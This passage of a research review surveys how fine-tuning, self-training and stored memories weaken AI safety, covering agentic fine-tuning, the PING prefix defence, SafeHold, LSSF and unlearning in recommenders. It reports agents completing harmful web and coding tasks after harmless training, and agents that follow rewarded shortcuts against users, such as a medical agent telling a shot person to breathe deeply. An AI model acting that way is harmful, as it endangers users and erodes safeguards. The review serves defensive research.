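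For practical use, Lubitzsch and colleagues look for a method that is a thousand times faster than retraining and within about 1% of its results. Most of the combinations they tested don't meet this standard. In most experiments, though, at least one method matches retraining, and they propose treating unlearning as a problem of choosing the right method. But a company can only find out which method matches retraining by retraining. Triantafillou and colleagues similarly note about the competition that if checking a method takes more computing than retraining, there is little reason to use the method. The check is worthwhile only if a method that passes once keeps working on later requests, and the batch-size results show that it can easily stop working.

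### Recommenders built on language models

Some newer recommenders are fine-tuned language models. The developer writes a user's history as text, asks whether the user would like a certain film or book, and trains the model to answer yes or no. *CURE* (Chen, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) argues that unlearning often goes wrong in these models because forgetting and retaining pull the same weights in opposite directions.

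CURE first looks for the internal connections that drive the answers. For each connection e between two components of the model, it estimates

I(e) = |Δ(e changed) − Δ|, where Δ = P(yes) − P(no)

The more precise version of CURE replaces one item in the user's history with a weakly related one, chosen to shift the answer as much as possible. It then estimates how much Δ would change if only connection e carried the signal from the altered history. Connections with a large effect form a "circuit."

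CURE finds one circuit for the forget set and one for the retain set. It trains components found only in the forget circuit solely to forget, and those found only in the retain circuit solely to preserve the original answers. For components in both, it removes the conflicting parts of the forget and retain gradients, much as SafeGrad does in chat models.

Chen and colleagues tested CURE on GPT-2 and Llama-2 7B, using film ratings from MovieLens and book ratings from Goodreads. They deleted 20% of the training data at once. On Goodreads with GPT-2, the unlearned model ranked a liked book above a disliked one about 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the retrained model. On the deleted data, CURE matched the retrained model's answers more closely than any other method tested, including SISA and RecEraser. It is hard to tell how closely, because the researchers must have rescaled their measure,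 Jensen–Shannon divergence. They report 0.98 for CURE and more than 3.7 for two other methods, but the measure can't exceed 1 on its usual scales.

The forgetting loss also has a different effect from retraining. It pushes the model's answers on the deleted data away from the original ones, whereas a retrained model would often give the same answers because of what it learned from similar users. CURE therefore has to push far enough to remove the data's effect without making the answers needlessly wrong.

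CURE was faster than the partition methods. On MovieLens with Llama-2, it took about 3 hours, compared with 14 for RecEraser and 37 for retraining. That saves useful time on one large deletion, but Chen and colleagues didn't test a long series of small deletions, which caused so much trouble in ERASE.

Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the language model stayed safe. They measured only recommendation quality, forgetting and speed. A company that builds a recommender from a chat model fine-tunes it on purchase histories, and even though this data is harmless, the training may make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. A test for this would have to account for one-word answers, which misled the classifier in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiments.

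## Does safety survive when chat models are trained into agents?

Safety often weakens when developers train a chat model to act as an agent, even if all the training tasks are harmless. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained three chat models to use websites, and the models then completed two to four times as many harmful tasks. But two of the three also refused slightly more often, so part of the rise came from greater skill. The team's remedy adds a sentence to the agent's output and does not change its weights. Much less evidence exists about defenses that act on an agent's weights. Stored memories of harmless work can also make agents less safe, even without any training.

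### What agentic training data look like

A language agent works in a loop. The model receives a goal, a record of its earlier actions and the current state of a web page or program, then writes the next action. Software carries out the action and returns the result to the model. Agentic fine-tuning data consist mostly of recorded loops in which an agent completed its task.

In the web tasks that Hahm and colleagues used, the model reads a simplified version of a page's code and writes one line, such as a command to click element 7 or type a date into element 22. In the coding tasks, it writes short Python programs, runs them and reads the output.

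The training tasks are all harmless, so the model has no reason to refuse them. It learns to begin each response with a step toward the goal, much as a chat model trained on Alpaca learns to answer immediately. The web tests also discourage refusal by instructing the agent to "try your best not to reject user's demand". Both the original and fine-tuned models received this instruction.

### Why refusing an action is different

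*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) points out that an agent can cause harm directly. A chat model can do so only through a person who acts on its answer. An agent may also need to stop partway through a task it has accepted, for example when it opens a file it was asked to upload and finds someone's medical records.

A refusal rate measures only part of an agent's safety, because refusing is sometimes the wrong response. In one of Plaut's examples, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't specify the new dose. The agent shouldn't guess, but it doesn't need to refuse, because it can look up the records or ask. In another example, a user asks the agent to send firefighters to a burning building, and refusing could be the most dangerous response.

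*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that training a model to reject bad instructions applies a method for harmful content to a problem about harmful actions. It favors strict limits on an agent's permissions.

### Before and after agentic fine-tuning

Researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, ran the web experiment. They fine-tuned each of three open chat models twice, once as a web agent and once as a coding agent. They measured skill on 165 ordinary web tasks from the WebArena-Lite benchmark and on 124 simulated household tasks that the agent solves by writing code.

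For harmful web tasks, Hahm and colleagues built WebDojo, a benchmark with seven mock websites, including a shop that sells illegal drugs and a file-sharing site. Its harmful tasks take at most four steps each, and the team evaluated the agents on 63 of them. Fixed rules determine whether the agent completed a task from the state of the website, and whether it refused from phrases such as "I can't". The harmful coding tasks came from RedCode-Exec, an existing benchmark, and included deleting a system file that holds user accounts.

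Each cell in the table gives the rate before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Ordinary web tasks completed | Harmful web tasks completed | Harmful web tasks refused | Harmful coding tasks completed | Harmful coding tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.42% → 22.42% | 23.81% → 61.90% | 31.75% → 7.94% | 43.38% → 66.06% | 15.17% → 2.60% |
| GLM-4-9B | 5.45% → 16.97% | 26.98% → 53.97% | 3.17% → 4.76% | 63.29% → 72.39% | 13.70% → 1.48% |
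| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.03% → 7.27% | 14.29% → 57.14% | 3.17% → 12.70% | 58.33% → 86.02% | 6.02% → 3.10% |

After the team fine-tuned two commercial models as coding agents, both completed more of the harmful coding tasks and refused less often. Gemini 2.0 Flash's completion rate rose from 50% to 78%, and its refusal rate fell from 20% to 3%. GPT-4o mini's completion rate rose from 30% to 42%, but its refusal rate fell only from 40% to 37%.

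The original models were already unsafe as agents. Llama refused fewer than a third of the harmful web tasks, and the other two refused about 3%. The instruction not to reject the user's demands may have contributed to these low refusal rates.

### Less willing to refuse, or better at the job?

An agent may complete a harmful task, refuse it, or fail without refusing. The percentages for the web tasks convert into whole numbers out of 63, if no task counted as both completed and refused:

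| Model | Completed | Refused | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 → 39 | 20 → 5 | 28 → 19 |
| GLM-4-9B | 17 → 34 | 2 → 3 | 44 → 26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9 → 36 | 2 → 8 | 52 → 19 |

GLM and Qwen completed more harmful tasks because of fewer failures, not fewer refusals. Llama completed 24 more harmful tasks and refused 15 fewer. The drop in refusals can account for most of the increase, and the other nine completions reflect fewer failures.

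Counting only the tasks that a model either completed or refused roughly adjusts for skill. Llama refused 57% of these tasks before fine-tuning and 11% afterwards. GLM's refusal rate fell slightly, from 11% to 8%, and Qwen's stayed at 18%. So fine-tuning made Llama much less likely to refuse web tasks, but mainly made the other two better at completing them.

WebDojo also has 70 harmless tasks with similar wording, which could provide a better test. If success rose as much on these as on the harmful ones, skill would be the likely explanation. Hahm and colleagues report that the fine-tuned agents completed between 69% and 76% of a sample of harmless tasks, but they don't report how many the original models completed.

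Refusals fell more consistently in coding, where all five models refused less after fine-tuning. Even there, Qwen's completions rose by 28 percentage points while its refusals fell by only three.

Whether an agent does harm because of its skill or its willingness matters for choosing a defense, even though it makes no difference to the person harmed. A method that preserves a model's refusals during fine-tuning could have done little for GLM on the web, because GLM refused only two tasks before fine-tuning.

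Small differences in these results mean little. In a later experiment in the same paper, the fine-tuned Llama web agent completed 76.2% of harmful tasks and refused none, compared with 61.9% and 7.9% in the main results. That is a difference of nine completed tasks, far more than GLM's one extra refusal.

### What "I can't" costs

The original Llama model began all its refusals on WebDojo with "I cannot". After fine-tuning, the model gave a high probability to words that begin an action. This fits the view that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, so the team tried starting every response with "I can't" and letting the fine-tuned model continue.

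| Tasks completed by the Llama agents | No prefix | "I can't" |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful web tasks | 76.2% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary web tasks | 22.4% | 10.3% |
| Harmful coding tasks | 63.4% | 48.1% |
| Ordinary coding tasks | 84.3% | 46.8% |

The prefix stopped all the harmful web tasks but also more than half of the useful ones. The paper also reports a 100% refusal rate, but that may be automatic because WebDojo's rules count this exact phrase as a refusal. The completion rate is better evidence because it depends on what happened on the website.

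In coding, the prefix was far less effective, and its drawbacks were almost as large. The agent still completed nearly half of the harmful tasks, even though every response opened with "I can't". Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, found a similar problem in a coding model fine-tuned on harmful examples. On 32 harmful requests, the model had at least a 90% probability of opening with a refusal, but in 22 of those cases it went on to produce harmful content. Although their model answered in writing and didn't act through tools, opening with a refusal did not reliably prevent harmful behavior in either experiment.

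### PING: searching for a better sentence

PING, short for Prefix Injection Guard, looks for an opening sentence that makes the agent refuse harmful tasks and still do ordinary ones. The search for a web agent works as follows:

1. GPT-4o writes five candidate sentences.
2. The agent tries seven harmless and seven harmful tasks with each sentence at the start of its response.
3. Each sentence p gets a score: score(p) = share of harmless tasks not refused + share of harmful tasks refused.
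4. If the best score so far is at least 1.5, GPT-4o sees the top three sentences for each share and for the total, and writes five new ones. Otherwise it starts afresh, so that it doesn't keep varying poor sentences.
5. After 20 rounds, the sentence with the highest total becomes the agent's permanent prefix.

A prefix that made the agent refuse every task would score 0 for the harmless tasks and 1 for the harmful ones, for a total of 1. A prefix that produced the right response to six of the seven tasks in each group would score 6/7 + 6/7, or about 1.7. The search detects refusals by matching set phrases, so its score for harmless tasks measures whether the agent tried them, but not whether it succeeded.

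The best-performing sentences are ordinary. The one for Gemini as a coding agent is "As a prudent and ethical assistant, I will avoid the potential risk." For web agents, the sentence begins with a # sign, which marks it as a comment so that it doesn't interfere with the command that follows. Good sentences usually appeared within three or four rounds.

With PING, the Llama web agent refused 79.4% of the harmful tasks and completed 9.5%. This made it safer than the original chat model, which refused 31.8% and completed 23.8%. Across the three web agents, refusals rose by an average of 68 percentage points, while success on ordinary tasks fell by about two points.

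The gains varied more in coding. The next table gives refusal rates on harmful coding tasks and includes WildGuard, a separate model that screens requests and responses.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | With WildGuard | With PING | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.2% | 2.6% | 12.2% | 35.6% | 39.1% |
| GLM-4-9B | 13.7% | 1.5% | 31.8% | 63.5% | 63.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.0% | 3.1% | 32.6% | 29.9% | 38.9% |
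| GPT-4o mini | 40.1% | 37.0% | 53.0% | 73.0% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19.9% | 3.2% | 26.9% | 69.5% | 80.8% |

Refusal rates were higher with PING than with WildGuard for every model except Qwen. But the Llama and Qwen agents with PING still failed to refuse about two thirds of the harmful tasks.

Hahm and colleagues also looked at why the prefix works. They trained probes to tell harmful chat requests from harmless ones, then applied them to the agents. The probes classified harmful web requests as harmful when their readings were averaged over the request, but as harmless just before the agent's response. PING switched that later reading back to harmful. The shift toward harmless resembles what Cao and colleagues found in fine-tuned chat models, where the information about harm was still present but faded just before the answer. However, the probes were trained on chat requests and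 may be less accurate on web pages.

PING works while the agent is running and does not change the weights. Anyone who runs a copy of the model can leave out PING's sentence, as they can the written instruction that protected audio models. PING's results are also not evidence that a defense applied to the weights would work in agents.

### PTST, a defense from chat models

The team compared PING with PTST (Pure Tuning, Safe Testing), among other methods. PTST, which was developed for chat models, leaves safety instructions out of the prompt during fine-tuning and adds them only when the model is in use. The idea is that behavior learned under one kind of prompt will affect the model less under another.

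For the web agents, the added instructions told the model to put safety above every other rule, to decide first whether a task was safe, and to refuse if it wasn't. Hahm and colleagues report that PING produced more refusals than PTST in all three open models, on both web and coding tasks. They show the PTST results only on a graph, so its benefit is hard to state precisely.

PING had an advantage in this comparison. For the web agents, it used the best of 100 sentences tried on WebDojo tasks, while PTST used a single set of instructions. PTST's web prompt also kept the line about not rejecting the user's demands.

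The position of the words also seems to matter. When the team reran PING's search with the sentence at the end of the user's request instead of at the start of the response, the Llama web agent refused only 14.3% of the harmful tasks and completed 58.7%, even with the best sentence the search found. But position can't be decisive for every model. Refusals still rose sharply for GPT-4o mini and Gemini, although the team had to put the sentence in the request because developers can't start those models' responses.

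### Safety training that lasted

Plaut found that most of the agents' safety survived further training, despite expecting the training to undo it. The experiments used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which one language model imitates the tools and another scores the agent from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Most of the requests are legitimate, and the danger comes from carrying them out carelessly.

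The four open models in the main experiment scored poorly on safety at first, between 1.39 and 1.74, compared with 2.62 for GPT-5. They tended to act at the first opportunity. Given the request about the diabetes drug, Qwen2.5-7B made up a dose and entered it in the patient's record.

Plaut then trained the models with LoRA on pairs of recorded attempts at the same task, teaching them to prefer the safer one. After this training, Qwen asked which dose the user wanted. A second round taught the models to prefer the more helpful attempt, whether or not it was safe. To measure how much of the safety gain remained, Plaut calculated

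persistence = (S_both − S_help) / (S_safe − S_help)

S_safe is the safety score after safety training alone, S_help after helpfulness training alone, and S_both after safety training followed by helpfulness training. If these were 2.5, 1.5 and 2.34, persistence would be (2.34 − 1.5)/(2.5 − 1.5), or 84%. The actual average was also 84%, and individual models ranged from 64% to 105%.

This doesn't contradict the web-agent results, because the training and tests were different. The KAIST datasets show agents carrying out a task. In Plaut's data, an attempt's helpfulness score had almost no correlation with its safety score, so learning to be helpful didn't systematically involve learning to be careless. Plaut's models had also just been given safety training on the same kind of task, while the KAIST models had only their developers' safety training. Safety learned from agent tasks may last better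 than refusals learned in chat, but one benchmark isn't enough to establish that.

Plaut also can't rule out that the helpfulness training was too weak. When safety training came second, it erased nearly all of the earlier gain in helpfulness. Across training runs, safer models were generally less helpful, even when Plaut trained for both at once. Some attempts in the data scored well on both, for example by checking the records before acting, but the models didn't learn to work that way.

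### Agents that train themselves

Some agents generate their own training tasks and learn from the results. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call it "misevolution" when an agent's self-improvement has harmful side effects. The term covers agents that change their memory, tools or way of working, as well as those that change their weights.

In Absolute-Zero, one of the systems they tested, a single model invents coding problems and then solves them. Another, AgentGen, invents environments and trains an agent to plan in them. Every model from these two systems was less safe after self-training. When the researchers repeated Absolute-Zero's training for 200 steps and tested the models every ten, safety declined gradually.

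Some of the Absolute-Zero models started from base models, which usually have little safety behavior to lose. AgentGen is closer to the case of a chat model trained into an agent, because it started from an instruction-trained Llama model with 70 billion weights.

SEAgent learns to operate a computer by practicing the steps where it failed. After this self-training, it carried out the kinds of harmful instructions it used to refuse and no longer avoided phishing sites. Testing the agent only with harmful instructions would miss its failure to avoid phishing sites.

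Shao and colleagues point out that nobody selects the training examples in such systems, which makes it harder to add safety examples or filter the data. A developer could still constrain each training update, as SafeGrad does in chat models. That would require trusted examples that involve actions, and refusals of written requests might not be a good substitute.

### Memory without any training

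An agent can also learn by keeping notes. After each task, it stores a short lesson, and it later retrieves the lessons that seem relevant to a new task. If x is the new task and M(x) the retrieved lessons, the agent's output is

y = π_θ([x; M(x)])

A longer input can weaken safety in much the same way as a model update, even though the model π and its weights θ stay the same.

In one test, Shao and colleagues let a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B collect strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repairs, then asked it to write harmful programs, with those strategies in its input. The agent refused 54.4% of the requests, compared with 99.4% without the strategies, and its attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Greater skill can't explain the lost refusals, because the agent had refused almost everything at first. But it may explain some of the successful attacks, since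 a quarter of the requests ended in neither a refusal nor a success.

An agent can also learn bad shortcuts from its memory. In 40 invented cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, researchers gave leading models a record of which past actions had earned good feedback. Several models chose the action with the best past feedback in more than 60% of cases, even when it went against the interests of the user or the company. In one case, a medical agent reassured a person who had been shot and suggested deep breathing.

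Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested the effect of memory more broadly. They gave seven models memories from harmless tasks only, then measured attack success on two web benchmarks and one with simulated household tasks. Attack success rose in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safest of the seven on the web benchmarks, it rose from 17% to 23% on one of them.

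Input length alone can change how a model behaves, so the experiment also replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows attack success on the same web benchmark, with a memory system that keeps adding lessons as the agent works.

| Model | No memories | With memories | Extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
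| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The extra length made little difference, so most of the increase must come from what the memories contain. Retrieving more memories at a time made the agent even less safe.

The researchers also read cases where memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Sometimes the memories had only helped the agent format its commands correctly, so it could finish a task it had previously failed. The WebDojo results showed the same effect of skill. This formatting help accounted for at most 17% of the cases on the web benchmark, but 18% to 39% in the household tasks. In most of the other cases, the memories gave the agent a routine for completing tasks, and it followed that routine when it should have stopped.

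When Zhao and colleagues added memories of refusing harmful tasks, attack success rose much less, but the agents also completed fewer harmless tasks. The prefix "I can't" had the same drawback.

Defenses that correct gradients or repair weights don't apply here, because no training takes place. A safety test after every model update wouldn't catch the problem either, unless the testers load the agent's current memories.

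### Defenses in the weights, and tool unlearning

Tian and colleagues' method, SafeHold, acts on the weights of models that write code. The company running the fine-tuning keeps eight harmful requests with trusted refusals and uses them throughout training. One part of the method keeps the model's predictions for the first word of its answer close to the original model's. The other trains the model on the whole refusal, so that it doesn't begin with "I can't" and then help anyway.

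After harmful fine-tuning, SafeHold lowered the average attack success rate by 72 percentage points compared with no defense, and it outperformed five other methods by 24 to 71 points. Its two parts worked better together than either alone in all 15 combinations of model and test. The models wrongly refused fewer than 3% of harmless requests.

These results are promising for coding assistants, but they don't show that SafeHold would protect an agent. The tests measured whether a model would write malicious code, not whether it would stop halfway through a task after finding something dangerous. The fine-tuning data were also openly harmful, while the data used to train agents usually contain nothing harmful and train the model to act.

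*Safety Drift in Human-Centered Coding Agents* argues that ordinary, harmless customization, such as tuning an agent on a company's own code, can bring back unsafe behavior while the agent's usefulness stays the same or improves. It predicts that defenses will last only if they reshape the agent's behavior more deeply, rather than suppress unsafe behavior in a narrow set of situations. To test this, it proposes measuring safety, usefulness and tool use before and after each customization. The paper presents a position and a test plan, so developers can't yet use it to choose a defense.

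Tool unlearning would change an agent's weights so that it can no longer use a particular tool but can still use the others. This is useful only if the knowledge of how to use the tool is in the weights. If the tool is merely on the agent's list, the developer can remove it.

Removing a model's knowledge of outdated programming commands without damaging its other abilities can be hard. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) compares eight unlearning methods with AdaLoRA-L, which edits a model to use a new command in place of an old one. AdaLoRA-L was good at making the replacement, but it also changed how the models used unrelated commands, and their success rate on a general coding test fell by an average of 90%. The unlearning methods preserved the models' use of other commands much better.

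An outdated command is a much easier target for unlearning than a dangerous ability, because a developer can check whether the command still appears in code the model writes. An agent that has forgotten one tool for deleting files might write a short program that deletes them instead, so a test of tool unlearning would have to check whether the files are still there.

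## Do the fields cite and test each other's defenses?

Researchers in these fields often cite each other's findings and sometimes adapt or run each other's defenses. But when one team moves a defense to a new kind of model, other teams almost never replicate the result. Defenses mostly move from chat models and image classifiers to other kinds of models, and very few move in the other direction.

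### Four grades of contact

A citation is the weakest kind of contact between fields. It shows that researchers know a defense exists, but it isn't evidence that the defense works on their kind of model.

Adapting a defense takes more effort because researchers have to decide which parts to keep. If the adapted version works, the new parts may be the reason, as they may be in GIFT's adaptation of RepNoise.

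Researchers can also run another field's defense with few changes, usually as a baseline that a new method has to beat. This is a more direct test, but researchers promoting a rival method have little reason to look for the baseline's best settings. The result also depends heavily on the setup. Lisa did poorly in SafeGrad's experiments, where up to a quarter of the training data was harmful. *LSSF* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used Lisa as a baseline with only about 1% harmful data, and models using Lisa refused between 89% and 99% of harmful requests.

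The strongest grade is independent replication, in which a team with no stake in the method repeats an experiment and gets a similar result.

### Defenses that have crossed

The table draws on ten papers. Nine appeared in earlier sections because they ran or adapted a method outside the field it came from, or re-tested one that works on several kinds of model. The tenth, the LSSF paper, uses a defense from vision-language models on chat models. Because the papers were chosen for making connections between fields, the table can't show how common such connections are.

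| Method | From | To | Contact | Team | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected Gradient Unlearning | Image classifiers | Image generators | Adapted | Aladawi and colleagues | Stopped one style from returning, delayed one object |
| RepNoise | Chat models | Image generators | Adapted | Abdalla and colleagues | Delayed relearning |
| SISA | Classifiers | Recommenders | Run | Zhang and colleagues | Much worse recommendations |
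| Fanchuan, Kookmin, Seif | Image classifiers | Recommenders | Run | Lubitzsch and colleagues | Mixed, with some ruined models |
| GIF, CEU, IDEA | Graph models | Recommenders | Run | Lubitzsch and colleagues | Mixed, with some ruined models |
| NPO | Language models | Robots | Run | Ranjan and Polyzou | Close to the specialized method |
| SalUn | Image models | Robots | Run | Ranjan and Polyzou | More violations than the specialized method |
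| PTST | Chat models | Agents | Run | Hahm and colleagues | Fewer refusals than with PING |
| Activation steering | Language models | Vision-language models | Run | Gulati and Raval | Partial repair |
| Condition-number method | Image classifiers | Image generators | Run | Sarker and colleagues | No protection |
| VLGuard | Vision-language models | Chat models | Run | Zhou and colleagues | Large gain on one test, little on two others |
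| CLAMP | No single home field | Image and language models | Partly replicated | Li and colleagues | Worked again, but weakened when the fine-tuning changed |

The adapted methods look more successful than the ones that researchers ran with few changes. But the two teams that adapted a method were presenting the result as their own contribution, while most of the others were comparing an outside method with one of their own. The recommender benchmark is an exception, because all seven of its methods came from other teams.

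Only CLAMP comes close to the strongest grade. Li and colleagues used the inventors' code or finished models. Under the original fine-tuning, CLAMP again gave some protection to all three kinds of model. The replication is only partly independent because the two teams share an author.

### Which way the traffic runs

Findings move between fields most easily. Findings about chat models prompted both Kim and colleagues' study of image generators and Hahm and colleagues' fixed opening phrase for agents. Neither group had to make a chat-model defense work on a new kind of model.

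In their paper on the image-generator version of Projected Gradient Unlearning (PGU), Aladawi and colleagues list 26 references, only one of which is about chat models. They cite that paper, by Qi's team, alongside a study of image generators to support the claim that erased concepts return after unrelated fine-tuning. Qi's team tested refusals, not erased concepts, so their paper supports the claim only by analogy. Aladawi and colleagues cite no defenses for chat models, although one such defense, SafeGrad, also protects a model by removing part of a gradient.

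Unlearning methods spread mainly from classifiers to other models. *Generative Model Unlearning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same direction for models that produce text, images or sound. Recommender researchers joined this exchange late. Before ERASE, the CURE4Rec benchmark included only one method that avoids retraining, SCIF, which was itself a recommender method.

Some ideas do move the other way. The similarity gap ratio, which measures defenses but is not one itself, was first used for image generators and is now used for classifiers and language models too.

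The fields of recommenders and graph models (models that work on networks of linked items) come closest to a two-way exchange. ERASE runs three graph methods on recommenders, and *Graph Unlearning via Embedding Reconstruction* (2025) cites the paper that introduced RecEraser. The two fields overlap, since LightGCN and several other recommenders are graph models.

VLGuard is a weaker example than it seems of a vision-language defense being tested on chat models. It adds safety examples to the fine-tuning data. Zhou and colleagues replaced those examples with 500 from SafeInstr, a collection for text models, so the method they tested was very close to SafeInstr's own, which came from chat models.

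### LSSF: claimed and tested generality

LSSF, short for low-rank safety subspace fusion, repairs a chat model after fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues first make an unsafe copy of the original model by training it on 500 harmful requests with harmful answers. The difference between the two sets of weights is the "safety vector":

δ_safe = θ_safe − θ_unsafe

An earlier method, RESTA, adds this whole vector to the fine-tuned model. That can restore refusals, but the vector also contains changes that harm the model's other abilities. LSSF tries to add only the part that matters for safety. The original model processes 128 harmful requests paired with refusals, and a standard decomposition finds the main directions in which each layer's outputs vary. With these directions as the columns of a matrix U, the repaired weights are, in slightly simplified form,

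θ′ = θ_fine-tuned + α UUᵀ δ_safe

where α sets the strength of the repair. Suppose the safety vector would shift a layer's two outputs by 2 and 3, and only the first output varies much when the model refuses. Multiplying by UUᵀ keeps the shift of 2 and drops the 3.

To decide how many directions to keep, LSSF gives each one a share p of the total variation:

p_i = σ_i² / (σ₁² + … + σ_n²)

Here σ_i is the strength of direction i. The method keeps directions, starting with the strongest, until the sum of their −p_i log p_i terms passes a chosen fraction of the total for all n directions. It therefore keeps more directions in layers where safety is spread over more of them.

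In one experiment, the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to sort questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics, with some harmful examples in the training data. The last three columns give the refusal rate on three sets of harmful requests.

| Method | Task accuracy | AdvBench | HarmfulQA | CATQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 63% | 4% | 49% | 12% |
| VLGuard | 64% | 87% | 51% | 15% |
| RESTA | 25% | 33% | 86% | 62% |
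| Lisa | 45% | 89% | 97% | 89% |
| LSSF | 64% | 100% | 99% | 99% |

LSSF restored safety without lowering accuracy, while RESTA and Lisa reduced task performance. The refusal rates come from Llama Guard, so a harmless but meaningless answer could count as a refusal. VLGuard's result also depends heavily on the test, and it would seem to work well if judged only by AdvBench.

Zhou and colleagues call LSSF "independent of specific model architectures" and leave multimodal models to future work. They test only text models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 3 to 14 billion weights. The claim is reasonable if it means that the calculation can run on other architectures, because it needs only weights and activations. But it may not restore safety there, because it relies on harmful requests paired with refusals, and an image generator doesn't write refusals. For a vision-language model,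 a developer would have to decide whether to find the directions with typed requests, pictures or both.

Aladawi and colleagues also claim more for PGU than they tested. They describe it as compatible with any base unlearning method, but they tried it on four (ESD-U, ESD-X, UCE and Receler), with two concepts and one image generator. With Receler, the highest recognition rate for golf balls rose slightly, from 20% to 25%. CLAMP's developers made a similarly broad claim but tested it on three kinds of model, which is why other researchers could check it so directly.

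LSSF and PGU both build a projection from the main directions in a model's activations, but PGU uses it to remove changes in those directions and LSSF uses it to keep them. Neither paper cites the other method. LSSF's reference list also omits Modular LoRA and has no title that mentions unlearning. LSSF's fine-tuning starts from the safe model, so it would be worth checking whether the new weights learn to cancel the safety training, as they did in Kim and colleagues' image generators.

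### A defense cited but not run

Gulati and Raval's study of Gemma3-4B cites the earlier defenses Vaccine, Antidote and SafeInstr but doesn't test them. The researchers tested two other repairs. Further fine-tuning on about 2,000 harmless examples from an unrelated subject lowered the misalignment score on image questions from 70.7 to 40.8, while steering lowered it to 50.4 at best.

The reference to Vaccine also names the wrong authors. It begins with "Tiansheng Tamirisa" and gives seven other names, but Tiansheng Huang, Sihao Hu and Ling Liu wrote the paper. Tamirisa is the lead author of TAR, another defense, so whoever compiled the entry may have merged two papers. The same list includes one paper on steering twice, with a different surname for its first author each time. These mistakes don't affect the experiments, but they could mislead anyone who counts citations to measure a defense's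 influence.

### How surveys divide the subject

A bibliometric study, which counts citations across a whole field, could show how often these fields cite each other, but none seems to exist for unlearning. The closest is a systematic review called *Machine Unlearning*, which shares its main title with the 2019 paper that introduced SISA. A search in July 2024 found 972 papers, of which the reviewers categorized 261. They required the word "unlearning" in both the title and the abstract. That rule would exclude the original papers on ESD, UCE, Receler and MACE, whose titles refer to erasing or editing concepts. A citation study with the same rule would miss some of the citations between work on classifiers and work on image generators.

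Safety surveys have also often treated the fields separately. *Safety at Scale* (2025) reviews 574 technical papers. By its classification, none of the 12 earlier surveys it compares itself with covers both language models and diffusion models. It covers both, along with agents and three kinds of vision or vision-language model, but reviews each category separately. Recommenders aren't one of its model classes, and it mentions them only as an application of large models. Harmful fine-tuning isn't one of its ten types of attack either, though its category for poisoned training data may include some of that work.

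Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, also find that researchers tend to study threats in isolation. They group harmful fine-tuning with data poisoning and jailbreaks, and review work on images, language, audio and graphs. The earlier survey they list for harmful fine-tuning covers only language models.

Feng and colleagues argue that results in generative unlearning are hard to compare because researchers choose different targets, methods and measures. They propose one definition for every kind of output. For each request x and answer y, a judge gives a score h between 0 and 1 for how clearly the unwanted content is present. The risk of a model Q is then

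R(Q) = average of h(x, y) over requests x and the model's answers y

A stricter version of the definition takes the highest risk across altered forms of the requests, such as paraphrases or, for a multimodal model, pictures. Researchers could use this definition to state the goal in the same way for a chat model and an image generator, although they would need a different judge for each. But it covers only changes to the requests, not later changes to the model's weights, so an image generator could meet it at release and fail it after a customer first fine-tunes the model.

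## Which assumptions do the failures expose?

The failures expose eight rarely stated assumptions behind these defenses. At least seven also fail in chat models, so a new domain often makes an existing weakness easier to see. Some failures are specific to one domain, usually because "safe" or "forgotten" means something different there.

### Refusal is a matter of the first words

Several defenses protect the opening of an answer, on the assumption that it determines whether the model refuses. Qi's team designed a fine-tuning loss that protects the opening in chat models, and PING searches for a better opening sentence for agents. The assumption fails most clearly in coding agents, which still completed nearly half of their harmful tasks when every response began with "I can't". Hahm and colleagues found that, before fine-tuning, 86% of the Llama agent's refusals in these tasks had begun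 with those words, but the words alone evidently didn't make it refuse.

Opening words aren't enough in chat models either. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that models learn stock refusals largely as fixed strings of words. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful instructions began with the same four words, while the most common opening for ordinary instructions appeared in about 1% of answers. In training, a model learned to give one fixed refusal about as quickly as it learned to repeat an unrelated sentence. A model can therefore learn the phrase without learning much about why a request is harmful.

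Their remedy, NEST, trains the model on answers that explain what is wrong with each particular request. They gave the base version of Llama-3-8B safety training and then fine-tuned it on 10,000 harmless instructions. With NEST, the model gave harmful answers to 61% of harmful requests, compared with 80% after training on fixed refusals. Adding the remedy from Qi's team, which trains a model to recover from a harmful opening, raised the rate with NEST to 79%. NEST is the better remedy here, but the model was still unsafe, and an agent would need training on what to do as well as what to write.

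### Harmless content has harmless effects

A company that screens a customer's data for harmful examples and then fine-tunes as usual is assuming that harmless data won't weaken the model's safety. This assumption failed first in chat models, and later in image generators trained on Pokémon, audio models trained on harmless recordings and agents trained on ordinary web tasks.

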